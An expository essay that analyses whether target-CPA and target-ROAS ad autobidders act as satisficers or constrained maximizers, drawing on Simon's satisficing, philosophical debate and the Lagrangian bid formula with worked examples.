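# Whether target-CPA and target-ROAS bidders are satisficers or constrained maximizers

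## How target-CPA and target-ROAS bidding works

Online platforms such as Google Ads and Microsoft Advertising auction advertising space one showing of an ad at a time. There are far too many auctions for a person to follow, so most advertisers leave the bidding to software. According to Google's 2021 guide *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, more than 80% of Google's advertisers were already using automated bidding. In *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) explain that the advertiser submits a goal and some constraints, and an autobidder turns them into a bid for each search, using predictions of how each possible showing of the ad would perform.

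A conversion is an action the advertiser wants from a user, such as a purchase or a sign-up. An advertiser can give the autobidder a target CPA (cost per acquisition, or cost per action), which is the average cost per conversion the bidder should maintain. The advertiser can also set a target ROAS (return on ad spend), which is the average return the bidder should maintain, where return is conversion value divided by cost. Both targets are averages over many auctions, but the bidder has to bid in one auction at a time.

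### One auction

Google runs an auction every time someone searches on Google or visits a site that shows its ads. A single results page can involve several auctions, because Google runs a separate one for each ad location. According to Google, the system first finds all the ads whose keywords match the search. It then drops those that cannot run, such as ads that target another country, and ranks the rest.

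An ad's rank depends on the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, and the searcher's location and device, among other factors. A very relevant ad can therefore take a better position than a rival with a higher bid. The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a click, and Google notes that the actual price is often lower.

Theorists usually simplify this to a contest in which the highest bid wins, and distinguish auctions by what the winner pays. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) gives the two standard rules. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the runner-up's bid in a second-price auction. If three advertisers bid $2.00, $1.50 and $0.90, the winner pays $2.00 under the first rule and $1.50 under the second.

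### From a prediction to a bid

In most campaigns the advertiser pays for clicks but wants conversions, and some clicks are much more likely to convert than others. Google's *About Smart Bidding* gives the example of a shoe shop that bids on the keyword "boots". Searches for "leather boots" and "boot repairs" both match the keyword, but the person searching for "leather boots" is a better prospect. Smart Bidding, Google's name for its conversion-based bidding strategies, also uses the user's device, city, browser and language, the hour of the day, and whether the user has visited the advertiser's site before. From such signals and the results of similar past searches, a machine-learning model estimates the chance that a click in the current auction will convert.

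In *Explaining Target CPA*, Luis Rijo (2026), founder of the trade site PPC Land, gives a simplified example of how the estimate becomes a bid. The target is multiplied by the predicted conversion rate, so a target of 50 euros per conversion and a predicted rate of 4% support a bid of about 2 euros per click. If the prediction falls to 1%, the same target supports only 50 cents. Both bids meet the target if the predictions are right, since a hundred clicks at 2 euros cost 200 euros and bring four conversions, while a hundred at 50 cents cost 50 euros and bring one.

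Google does not publish its exact formula, but it can't be just the target multiplied by the conversion probability. A bidder that always bid that product and often paid less than its bid would average below its target, so it can bid somewhat more (in theory, the exact amount can be solved for). Google's 2021 guide describes such a correction. When the recent average is below the target CPA, the algorithms may raise bids to win more competitive conversions until the average returns to the target. Advertisers can also raise or lower bids by changing the target. Google advises those who want to raise bids by a certain proportion to raise the target CPA by the same proportion.

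### The two targets

The arithmetic of the two measures is short:

- CPA = total cost ÷ number of conversions
- ROAS = total conversion value ÷ total cost

Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on ads and makes 100 sales of $40 each. Its CPA is $1,000 ÷ 100, or $10. Its sales total $4,000, so its ROAS is $4,000 ÷ $1,000, or 4, which Google writes as 400%.

Because every sale here is worth $40, a target CPA can be converted to an equivalent target ROAS by dividing $40 by the CPA. A $10 CPA is therefore a 400% ROAS, and a lower CPA means a higher ROAS. The two targets also produce the same bid. For a click with a 5% chance of a sale, the simplified bid under the target CPA is 5% of $10, or 50 cents. Under the target ROAS, the click's expected value is 5% of $40, or $2. A 400% target requires $4 back for each dollar spent, so the bid is a quarter of the $2, which is also 50 cents.

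Target-CPA and target-ROAS bidders bid differently when sales differ in value. Suppose two clicks each have a 5% chance of converting, one into a $20 sale and the other into an $80 sale. A bidder with a $10 target CPA ignores the value of the sale, so it bids 50 cents for either click. A bidder with a 400% target ROAS bids 25 cents for the first and $1 for the second. Aggarwal and colleagues accordingly treat target ROAS as the general case and target CPA as the version in which all conversions count equally. The difference matters little to whether these bidders are satisficers or constrained maximizers, and most of what is true of a target-CPA bidder is also true of a target-ROAS bidder, with "conversion value" in place of "conversions".

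Both targets are averages. An advertiser with a $10 target CPA may pay $6 for one sale, $9 for a second and $15 for a third and still meet the target, because the three average $10. A bidder with a maximum of $10 would have to turn down the $15 sale, however cheap the other two were. Google's first product of this kind, Conversion Optimizer, launched as a beta in September 2007 and asked advertisers for the highest CPA they would accept. Google added the option of a target average in May 2010, after advertisers said that they thought in averages, as Rijo recounts.

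An advertiser's actual average CPA or ROAS can still miss the target. The model's predictions may be wrong, competitors may raise their bids, or the advertiser may change its website. Some conversions also arrive days after the click. For these reasons, Google recommends judging a target-CPA campaign over a period with at least 30 conversions, and a target-ROAS campaign over one with at least 50.

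### The budget, and bidding without a target

The budget is a separate setting that limits how much the campaign spends, whatever the spending buys. On Google Ads the advertiser enters an average daily budget, which the campaign may exceed on a busy day. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* gives the limits for most campaigns as twice that budget in a day and 30.4 times it in a month. A budget of $100 a day therefore allows up to $200 on one day and $3,040 over the month.

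Either the target or the budget can limit a campaign's spending. A campaign with a $10 target CPA and a $100 daily budget will spend only $60 if the market can supply just six conversions a day at an average of $10. If the market could supply thirty at that average, buying them all would cost $300, so the budget would run out first and the campaign would be budget-limited. Google gives such campaigns a "Limited by budget" status and, according to its *Changes to target based bid strategies*, changed how its target-based bidders behave in them from 17 August 2026. The model in *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) also separates the two limits, with one constraint that keeps total cost within the budget and another on cost per acquisition.

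An advertiser can also bid without a target. The Maximize conversions strategy tries to spend the full daily budget on as many conversions as possible. In the market with six conversions at an average of $10, it would also spend the remaining $40. If the next conversions cost $20 each, it would buy two more, for a total of eight at an average of $12.50. Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding* therefore warns advertisers who spend much less than their budget that this strategy could increase their spending significantly. Maximize conversion value does the same for the total value of conversions, and Google's *About Maximize conversion value bidding* adds that with a target ROAS it behaves like Target ROAS.

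| Strategy | What the bidder counts | What the advertiser sets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize conversions | Conversions | A budget |
| Target CPA | Conversions | A budget and an average cost per conversion |
| Maximize conversion value | Conversion value | A budget |
| Target ROAS | Conversion value | A budget and an average return on spending |

### "Maximize" and "target"

Google describes target-CPA and target-ROAS bidding as maximizing an outcome while aiming for an average target. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* says the strategy sets bids to get "as many conversions or customer actions as possible", while Google tries to keep the cost per conversion "equal to the target CPA you set". In its example with a $10 target, the bidder tries to get as many conversions as possible within the budget, at an average of $10 each. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* says the strategy sets bids to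 maximize conversion value while aiming for an average return equal to the target.

Elsewhere, Google's description is closer to satisficing. On its Maximize conversions page, Google says the goal of target-based strategies is to achieve the target "rather than spending your full budget to maximize conversions". The academic definitions are closer to constrained maximization. Aggarwal and colleagues define the target-CPA advertiser as wanting to maximize conversions while keeping their average cost *no more than* the target, and Badanidiyuru's definition is the same in substance. "No more than $10" differs from "equal to $10" because an average of $7 meets only the first condition.

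Google has also changed how it names these products. In April 2021, it announced in *A change to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized* that Target CPA would become an optional setting within Maximize conversions, and Target ROAS an optional setting within Maximize conversion value. When the change reached Search campaigns that July, Google said that bidding behaviour would stay the same. Since June 2026, it has been reversing the bundling by renaming "Maximize conversions with a Target CPA" to "Target CPA", and "Maximize conversion value with a Target ROAS" to "Target ROAS". Google describes this as "purely a visual change" in *Changes to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized for Search campaigns*.

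Google's post for software developers is harder to read that way. In it, Google (2026) says the new labels separate "volume-focused" from "target-focused" goals. It adds that campaigns with a target will concentrate on reaching it and will not lower their bids to maximize volume when the budget is tight. This sounds like a change in behaviour, but Google says in the same post that the update changes only the labels, not the bidding logic. The remark about lower bids most likely refers to the separate change of August 2026, which concerns campaigns with tight budgets.

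Microsoft had meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. From 4 August 2025 it stopped offering Target CPA and Target ROAS as separate strategies for new campaigns, and made them optional goals within Maximize conversions and Maximize conversion value. Campaigns already using the old strategies carried on as before, and according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Target CPA and Target ROAS Going Away On August 4th* (2025), the strategies would work the same way. The new wording fit Microsoft's earlier account of target CPA. Its November 2023 post *New bid strategies for Audience ads and other product updates* describes a bidder that maximizes conversions within the budget, with the target as one of its optional "guardrails".

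One company now lists the target under "maximize", the other has just moved it out, and both say the renaming didn't change the bidding, so we can't tell from the names what kind of agent the bidder is. "Maximize" suggests a constrained maximizer, an agent that gets as much of something as it can within stated limits. "Target" suggests something closer to a satisficer, an agent that accepts an option meeting a set level and does not look for or prefer a better one. The question is whether a bidder that buys as many conversions as it can at an average of $10 is a constrained maximizer, a satisficer, or neither.

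## What satisficing means

By the definition just given, a satisficer neither looks for nor prefers anything better than an option that meets its level. Not looking is different from not preferring, since someone who has stopped looking for a better flat may still take one if a friend offers it. Operations researchers also use "satisficing" to mean planning to meet targets. Philosophers don't use the word uniformly either. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of philosophers' essays, Michael Byron asks whether his contributors are all talking about the same thing and leaves the question open.

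### A rule for stopping a search

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon set out the idea in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economists usually assumed that a decision maker can value every possible outcome, work out which option leads to the best one, and choose it. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can go about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he could cut the lines of play he examined to fewer than 100.

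The word "satisficing" came a year later. According to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since, Simon introduced it in a 1956 paper about how an organism with very limited mental powers can keep itself alive. They summarize his basic model in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level, the level at which an outcome counts as good enough.
2. Search until you find the first option that meets or exceeds it.
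3. If nothing does within a fixed period, change the level and go back to step 2.

Simon's example is a man selling his house. Each day he sets the lowest price he will accept, and if no offer meets it, he sets a new price the next day. He might start at $18,000 and lower the price by $1,000 a day.

| Day | Acceptance price | Best offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | $14,500 | Refuses |
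| 2 | $17,000 | $15,500 | Refuses |
| 3 | $16,000 | $15,000 | Refuses |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,200 | Sells |

The seller accepts $16,200 without calculating any probabilities. A buyer offering $17,500 might have come along on the fifth day, but the seller has stopped looking by then.

Simon suggests, as a "vague principle", that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A more persistent seller might keep his price and search more widely instead of lowering it. Used-car dealers behave much like the man selling his house. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all the dealers they studied started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars at one dealership can therefore have different prices if one has been there longer.

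If Simon's seller gets two offers above his acceptance price on the same day, he takes the higher one. So he prefers more money to less, and his aspiration level determines only when he stops looking. Artinger and colleagues add that Simon later thought "best so far" summarized satisficing better than "good enough".

### Indifference above a level

The same 1955 paper is also the origin of a stronger reading. To simplify the decision, Simon let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. If *x* is the sale price and *A* is the aspiration level, then:

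- u(x) = 1 if x is at least A
- u(x) = 0 if x is less than A

*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses almost exactly this function to formalize Simon's idea in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

Suppose A is $15,000. If the function accurately describes what the seller wants, he doesn't care whether he gets $16,000 or $25,000, even when he has both offers at the same time.

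Simon expected the objection that any rational person would want the $25,000. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never has to choose between the higher and lower offers. He also said that the two-valued pay-off function may be a fair approximation if extra money matters much less above a certain level. Simon was treating the function as a simplification, and neither reply required him to assume that the seller had no use for the other $9,000.

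Artinger and colleagues describe a family of models that keep the aspiration level but drop the search, and they call this a widespread interpretation of satisficing. These models value every outcome above the level equally, which they find somewhat counterintuitive. A softer version by Diecidue and van de Ven (2008) starts from ordinary expected utility, adds a bonus for the chance of reaching the level and subtracts a penalty for the chance of missing it. Under this version, a seller whose aspiration level is $15,000 cares especially about reaching it but still prefers $25,000 to $16,000.

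Formally, even the coin-tossing seller is a maximizer, because he maximizes u. Anyone's set of acceptable options can be turned into a maximization problem in the same way, by scoring each acceptable option 1 and every other option 0. We therefore learn little from the fact that an agent's behaviour can be written as maximization. The useful question is whether the agent always gains from more of the thing at issue, such as money or conversions.

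### Meeting targets

Simon pointed out the link between satisficing and operations research. In linear programming, a standard method of planning under limits, a feasible plan respects all the limits, and an optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. A factory manager with 200 workers might want the most profitable plan they can carry out. If the manager instead asks only for a profit of at least $1 million, that requirement becomes another limit, and any plan that meets all the limits will do.

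Abraham Charnes and William Cooper extended this to plans with uncertain results. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they distinguished an "E model", which maximizes the expected value, a "V model", which minimizes the variance, and a "P model", which maximizes a probability. They offered the P model as a way to study Simon's satisficing. Charnes and Kirby explain in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1965) that a planner using a P model wants the best possible chance of reaching a set level and gains nothing by going above it.

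The house seller can show the difference. Suppose he needs $15,000 and has two ways to sell:

| Way of selling | Possible results | Expected price | Chance of at least $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sale | 90% chance of $15,500, 10% chance of $10,000 | $14,950 | 90% |
| Auction | 60% chance of $22,000, 40% chance of $13,000 | $18,400 | 60% |

A planner using the E model chooses the auction, while one using the P model chooses the private sale. Maximizing the chance of success is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of Simon's two-valued pay-off, so the P model treats all prices above $15,000 as equally good. The P model has no rule for stopping the search early, so a planner may go through every available plan to find the one most likely to succeed.

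Goal programming, another technique from operations research, sets a target for each goal and minimizes the total deviation from the targets. *Shared value economics* (2020) calls it probably the most widely used way of putting Simon's satisficing into practice. But it differs from Simon's two-valued pay-off, which treats sales at $14,900 and $10,000 as equal failures when the target is $15,000. Goal programming counts the first as a miss of $100 and the second as a miss of $5,000. If the planner also counts overshooting as a deviation, a sale at $25,000 is worse than one at $15,000. That would be absurd for a house, but it could make sense for a factory that has to match its output to its orders.

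The loosest usage comes from machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, engineers with several performance measures and no good way to combine them may optimize one and "satisfice" the others. They might make a classifier as accurate as possible while keeping its running time and false positive rate within set limits. "Satisfice" here means little more than "respect a limit", so in this sense every constrained maximizer satisfices its constraints.

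### Is it only maximizing with search costs?

Many economists think satisficing differs less from maximizing than Simon supposed. Looking for options takes time and money, and someone who accounts for both will often stop before finding the best option. Suppose the seller has an offer of $16,200 that will stay open, and he thinks another week has a 20% chance of bringing one $1,000 higher. Waiting would gain him $200 on average, so if a week's upkeep of the house costs $300, he should sell now. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as commonplace in economics, people with limited means and knowledge are "utility maximizers after all" once we know all their constraints.

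Some of the support for this objection comes from Simon himself. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he showed how to calculate the best acceptance price by working backwards from the last day. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and must take whatever comes on the third day.

- On day 3 he can expect $15,000, the average offer.
- On day 2 he should therefore accept only offers above $15,000. Half the time he gets $16,000 or $18,000, and otherwise he waits for an expected $15,000, which makes $16,000 on average.
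- On day 1 he should accept only offers above $16,000. Following the whole plan brings him $16,500 on average.

A seller who decided that $14,000 was good enough on the first two days would average about $15,940, roughly $560 less than the maximizing seller. But the maximizing seller also has an acceptance price that falls from day to day, so anyone who saw only his prices might take him for a satisficer.

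Artinger and colleagues report that the best way to search often takes this form. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates one at a time, knows only how each ranks against the earlier ones, and can't call anyone back. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by passing over the first 37% and then hiring the first who ranks above all of those.

A person can maximize by using an aspiration level, but having one doesn't mean that they are maximizing. Simon replied that people generally don't know the costs and probabilities needed for the calculation. To find the best acceptance price, the seller would need almost complete information about the offers he might receive on every later day. Without that information, he starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it.

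The philosopher David Schmidtz adds in *Rationality within Reason* (1992) that the two kinds of seller stop for different reasons, even when they stop at the same moment. The satisficer stops because the offer is good enough, while the maximizer stops because the chance of a better offer, multiplied by the gain from it, is less than the cost of looking. If the weekly upkeep fell from $300 to $100, the maximizer would keep looking for another week, but the satisficer would still sell.

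Schmidtz also argues that finding the best stopping point requires a search of its own. A shopper who wanted to know exactly when to stop looking for a better toothpaste would need information about toothpaste that isn't worth gathering. The economist may answer that a rough estimate is enough, but Schmidtz responds that a shopper who relies on one is satisficing about when to stop.

In an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), which Artinger and colleagues describe, participants indicated their preferred option at every moment, so the researchers could follow the search as well as the final choice. A satisficing model fitted best, with people examining the options one by one and stopping when they found one above their aspiration level. This is good evidence that people use aspiration levels, but weaker evidence that the levels ignore search costs, since other experiments have found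 that people who can learn from experience come close to the optimal stopping rule.

A seller's acceptance price shows that the seller will stop at an offer that meets it. Whether the seller is satisficing depends on how the seller set that price.

### Knowingly taking less than the best

When two offers are already known, search costs give no reason to take the worse one, and Simon's satisficers don't take it. In a later paper he wrote that a firm with several options above its aspiration level "will choose the best of those known to be available". The philosopher Michael Slote quotes this remark but goes further, arguing in his 1985 lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that a rational person may sometimes knowingly turn down a better option for one that is good enough.

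One of Slote's examples is an afternoon snack. You had a good lunch, and you would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator next to your desk. You aren't on a diet or worried about spoiling your dinner, but you leave the snack alone because you are fine as you are. In another example, the hero of a fairy tale has one wish and asks for enough money to live comfortably, though he could have asked for far more. Slote also changes the story of the house seller. The seller has a firm offer that he thinks is good enough, and he accepts it at once, even though his agent points out that he could wait a few days for a better one at no risk.

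One could object that these people don't see the extra as good for them. Slote replies that what someone wants can differ from what would benefit them, as when people sacrifice themselves for others. The hero can admit that he would be better off with more money and still not want it.

Philip Pettit, another philosopher, made the sharper objection that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Slote answers that we don't always need a reason to pick one option over another, since otherwise we could never choose between two equally good ones. He adds that a moderate person does have such a reason, because great wealth is much more than she needs. The first answer is weak, because the options in Pettit's case are not equally good. The second is better, though it will persuade only someone who already shares the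 moderate person's outlook.

Schmidtz agrees with Pettit. Suppose a seller has firm offers of $200,000 and $210,000, both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. He can't justify taking the smaller one by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too. Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes sense only as a local means to a global aim. A person who stops at the first adequate house, for example, has more time for children, work and health, so settling for that house can help make their life as a whole go as well as possible.

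He also thinks Slote's house seller draws on intuitions from the real housing market, where it is risky to turn down a good offer.

In a footnote to the lectures, Slote considers a seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 and says that a moderate person may accept the higher one. He argues that although holding out for more can look like "grubbing", taking an offer already made isn't grubbing, and the seller can't be sure that he will never need the extra $10,000.

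Slote's view remains the minority view. In *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004), his essay in Byron's collection, he acknowledges that many economists and philosophers accept satisficing only as part of a larger maximizing aim. But the philosopher Chris Tucker says there is a consensus that people who don't know all their options may take the best one they know of, provided it is good enough.

Separating satisficing from moderation, as Schmidtz does, resolves much of the disagreement. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, and satisficing concerns how they pursue it. A satisficer can set an immoderate threshold, such as being a millionaire by thirty, and someone with modest wants can pursue them as efficiently as possible. Slote's most convincing cases, the snack and the wish, are about people who want only so much. They show that a person's wants can be fully met, but not that someone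 who still wants more may rationally take less.

### What each sense would require of an ad bidder

None of these authors discusses ad bidders, so the tests below are inferred from the definitions. Suppose a bidder has a target CPA of $10. One set of bids would bring 200 conversions at an average of $6, and a higher set would bring 300 at an average of $8. Both averages are below the target, and the budget covers either set.

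A bidder that satisfices by stopping its search would try bids until it found a set that met the target, then keep them. If it first found the set that yields 200 conversions, it would never discover the one that yields 300. It might well choose the set that yields 300 if it already knew of both.

A bidder that is indifferent above its level would have no preference between the two, even with full information about both. Any average of $10 or less would fully meet its goal, so the extra 100 conversions would make no difference to it. Whether it bought them would depend on an incidental detail of its design.

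A bidder that aims only to meet targets could buy either the 200 or the 300, depending on how its aim is defined. If it maximized its chance of ending the month at or below $10, it would tend to buy the 200, because an average of $6 leaves more room for bad predictions. If it minimized its distance from $10 in either direction, as in some goal programming, it would buy the 300, because $8 is closer. If it "satisficed" the cost in the machine-learning sense while maximizing the number of conversions, it would be a constrained maximizer, so it would buy the 300 and keep raising its bids as long as the average stayed within $10.

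## The bidder as a constrained maximizer

Theorists who study target-CPA bidders usually define them as maximizing conversions subject to a limit on cost. They write the advertiser's request as an optimization problem, then solve it to find the best bid in each auction.

### The problem

Take all the auctions that a campaign could enter in a day. For each auction, let q be the chance that winning it leads to a conversion, and c the cost of winning it. Let x be 1 if the bidder wins the auction and 0 if it doesn't. If T is the target CPA, the bidder's problem is to:

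- maximize the sum of x × q, which is the expected number of conversions
- keep the sum of x × c at or below T times the sum of x × q

Dividing both sides of the second line by the number of conversions shows that the average cost per conversion must be no more than the target.

In *Autobidding with Constraints*, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), then working at Google, put the problem in this form for many products at once. The advertiser maximizes total value under any number of limits, each of which caps spending at a fixed sum plus an allowance for each item won. A budget is a limit with no allowance, and a target CPA has no fixed sum, only an allowance of T for each expected conversion. They point out that the cap on spending under a target CPA therefore depends on what the bidder wins. With a $10 target, a bidder may spend $1,000 if that brings 100 conversions, and $10 million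 if that brings a million.

The two kinds of limit often appear together. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an advertiser who wants as many conversions as possible without spending more than $1,000 in total or $5 per conversion. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues uses the same problem and adds an optional term that subtracts some or all of the cost from the objective. That term is zero for a bidder that maximizes conversions.

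Recent work keeps this form. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, use the two lines above, as does Badanidiyuru (2026). Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *TUGB*, add a budget constraint in their model of the bidder that the Chinese retailer JD.com runs on its search ads. The Alibaba model in *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* allows several cost limits at once. *HOBA* (2026) and *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) state the problem in terms of conversion value, with a limit on cost per dollar of value or, equivalently, a minimum return.

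*OneBid* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a bidder that has run on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou since May 2026. It differs from the standard form only in having a lower limit as well as an upper one on its ratio of cost to conversion value, so it can miss its range by buying very cheaply. This bears on whether a target is a cap, but the bidder still maximizes total conversion value.

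### One market at a $10 target

Suppose 500 conversions are on sale in a day, 100 at each of $4, $8, $12, $16 and $20. These are prices per conversion, not per click. If a click costs 80 cents and has a 5% chance of leading to a sale, the price per conversion is $16. The bidder has a $10 target and more budget than it can use. To get as many conversions as possible, it buys the cheapest first:

| Price of each conversion | Conversions so far | Total cost | Average cost |
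|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 100 | $400 | $4 |
| $8 | 200 | $1,200 | $6 |
| $12 | 300 | $2,400 | $8 |
| $16 | 400 | $4,000 | $10 |
| $20 | 500 | $6,000 | $12 |

The bidder buys 400 conversions for $4,000, an average of $10, and pays $16 each for the last hundred. If it refused any conversion above $10, it would buy only 200, for $1,200.

The cheap conversions let the bidder buy the expensive ones and still meet its target. Each $4 conversion costs $6 less than the target, and each $8 conversion costs $2 less, so the first 200 leave $800 of slack. The hundred at $12 use $200 of it, and the hundred at $16 use the other $600.

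In *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) show the same thing with an example of two auctions. An advertiser has a target of 4, and its highest rival bids 5 in one auction and 1 in the other. If the advertiser bids its target in both, it wins only the cheaper auction and pays 1. If it bids above 5 in both, it wins both for a total of 6, an average of 3, still below its target.

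The refusing rule does at least set a minimum bid. In a second-price auction, bidding less than the target times the conversion probability can only lose the bidder conversions, so Liaw and Zhu assume that no target-CPA bidder does this. Bidding more is worthwhile as long as the bidder's constraints have slack. Aggarwal and colleagues note that such a bidder will often reach the limit set by either its target or its budget, unless spending more would gain it nothing.

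### From the problem to a bid

In practice the auctions arrive one at a time, so the bidder can't line them up by price. It needs a rule that it can apply to each auction separately and that still gives the best total. The standard method is to put a price on slack:

1. Slack is T times the number of conversions, minus the total cost. The target requires slack to be zero or more.
2. Choose a positive number a, and give every possible set of purchases a score equal to its conversions plus a times its slack.
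3. Each auction the bidder wins then adds q + a × (Tq − c) to the score, whatever happens in the other auctions.
4. An auction is worth winning if it doesn't lower the score. Rearranging, its cost must be at most (T + 1/a) × q.
5. Set a so that the resulting purchases use up the slack.

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the bidder can win the auctions it wants, and no others, by bidding the threshold itself:

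bid = (T + 1/a) × q

The variable a is a Lagrange multiplier, the number of extra conversions the bidder could get from one more dollar of slack. The bid stays close to the target when slack is scarce and a is large, but it can go well above the target when a is small because more slack would bring few extra conversions.

In the example market, a = 1/8 works. The bidder then bids $10 + $8, or $18, times the conversion probability. For a click with a 5% chance of a sale it bids 90 cents. It wins if the runner-up bids 80 cents, which makes a $16 conversion, and loses if a rival bids $1, which makes a $20 conversion. The scores give the same answer:

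| Price of each conversion | Slack from each | Score of each at a = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | +$6 | 1.75 |
| $8 | +$2 | 1.25 |
| $12 | −$2 | 0.75 |
| $16 | −$6 | 0.25 |
| $20 | −$10 | −0.25 |

Only the first four groups have positive scores, and those scores total 400, so no set of purchases can score above 400. Any set that meets the target has slack of zero or more, so its conversions cannot exceed its score. Therefore, no set that meets the target can contain more than 400 conversions.

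Any value of a from 1/10 to 1/6 would lead to the same purchases. With one more dollar of slack, the bidder could buy another tenth of a $20 conversion, because each uses $10 of slack. With one dollar less, it would lose a sixth of a $16 conversion. In a real market, with many more prices, the range would be much narrower.

A bidder also can't win part of a real auction, so it may not be able to use its slack exactly. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta show that this has little effect. When a target is the only limit, the rule comes within the value of two ad showings of the best possible result and breaks the target by at most two showings.

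Li, Lv and colleagues describe a common formula for such a bid, which multiplies the target by the predicted conversion probability and an adjustable factor. That factor would be 1.8 in the example market, but the bidder doesn't know it in advance and has to learn it during the auctions.

### Adding a budget

A budget puts a second price on every dollar the bidder spends. Let b be the number of extra conversions it could get from one more dollar of budget. Winning an auction now adds q + a × (Tq − c) − bc to the score, and setting the bid equal to the new threshold gives:

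bid = (1 + aT) / (a + b) × q

The formula appears in the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, and Balseiro and colleagues derive it with the target scaled to 1. Yuan and colleagues write the bid in an equivalent form, as a sum of two terms, one proportional to q and the other to T × q.

A multiplier is zero whenever its limit isn't reached. If the budget is larger than the bidder can use, b is zero and the formula reduces to (T + 1/a) × q. If the budget runs out while the average is below the target, a is zero and the bid is q/b, so the target has no effect on it.

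Suppose the bidder in the example market has a budget of $2,400. It buys 300 conversions at an average of $8, and the target would have allowed it to spend $600 more. The bidder makes these purchases if its highest bid is $14 per expected conversion, where b = 1/14. It could also work out a highest bid for each limit separately, $18 for the target and $14 for the budget, and use the lower one. Balseiro and colleagues study a system that does this.

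*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) derives the formula for clicks instead of conversions, then rewrites it so that the bid per conversion is a weighted average of 1/b and the target. The target gets more weight as a grows relative to b. The guide prints the limit without a budget as T/a, but this must be a mistake, since its own formula gives T + 1/a.

### Why the formula needs a second-price auction

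In a second-price auction, the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. Economists call an auction truthful if a bidder that wants the largest gap between value and payment does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. A target-CPA bidder has a different aim, but its score has the same structure. With a = 1/8, it should bid as if each conversion were worth $18 to it, although the advertiser set a target of $10. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* makes the same point for return targets. Bidding the item's value always secures the largest gap, but a bidder that maximizes value can typically do better with another bid.

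In a first-price auction, the same $18 bids would win the same 400 conversions but cost $7,200. If the bidder must bid the same amount per expected conversion everywhere, that amount is also its average cost. Badanidiyuru shows that the bidder's best bid without a budget is then the target times the conversion probability. If we treat the prices in the example market as rivals' bids, the bidder would win 200 conversions at $10 each, or $2,000.

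It could do better by varying its offers. If it knew every rival's bid, it could offer just over $4, $8, $12 or $16 as needed and again win about 400 conversions at an average of about $10. Without that knowledge, it has to estimate its chance of winning at each possible bid. According to *Guiding the Recommender* (2026), a bidder with only a budget constraint can submit its threshold in a second-price auction but must bid below it in a first-price one.

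Having several ad positions on one page causes another problem. The practical guide describes a popular design, the generalized second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid. In an example adapted from the guide, 20% of viewers click an ad in the upper position and 10% click one in the lower. Rivals bid $40 and $20 per click, and our bidder's threshold is $50.

- The auction gives our bidder the upper position at $40 a click. The gap between threshold and price is $10 a click, or $2 per showing.
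- In the lower position it would pay $20 a click. The gap would be $30 a click, or $3 per showing, so it would rather have had that position.
- A truthful auction would charge $30 a click for the upper position, leaving $4 per showing, so the position it wins would also be the one it prefers.

This is why Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta can prove that their formula is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful. The restriction matters in practice because Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, as the 2024 survey mentions. A different auction changes only the best way to bid, so the bidder is still a constrained maximizer because it still aims to maximize conversions under a limit on their average cost.

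### The 401st conversion

The bidder "wants" a conversion only in the sense that the conversion would raise its objective. That objective is the number of conversions, so the 401st raises it by one, just as the first does. If the objective were instead the square root of that number, each conversion would add less than the one before, with the first adding 1 and the 401st about 0.025. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 400 would gain nothing from the 401st.

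The bidder in the example market stops at 400 conversions because the next one costs $20. Buying it would bring the total cost to $4,020, but the target allows only $4,010 for 401 conversions. If the next one cost $10, the bidder would buy it.

The objective is also linear in *expected* conversions. Cost aside, the bidder is indifferent between 400 conversions for certain and an even chance of 800 or none. A planner maximizing the chance of reaching at least 400, as in the P model, would take the certain 400.

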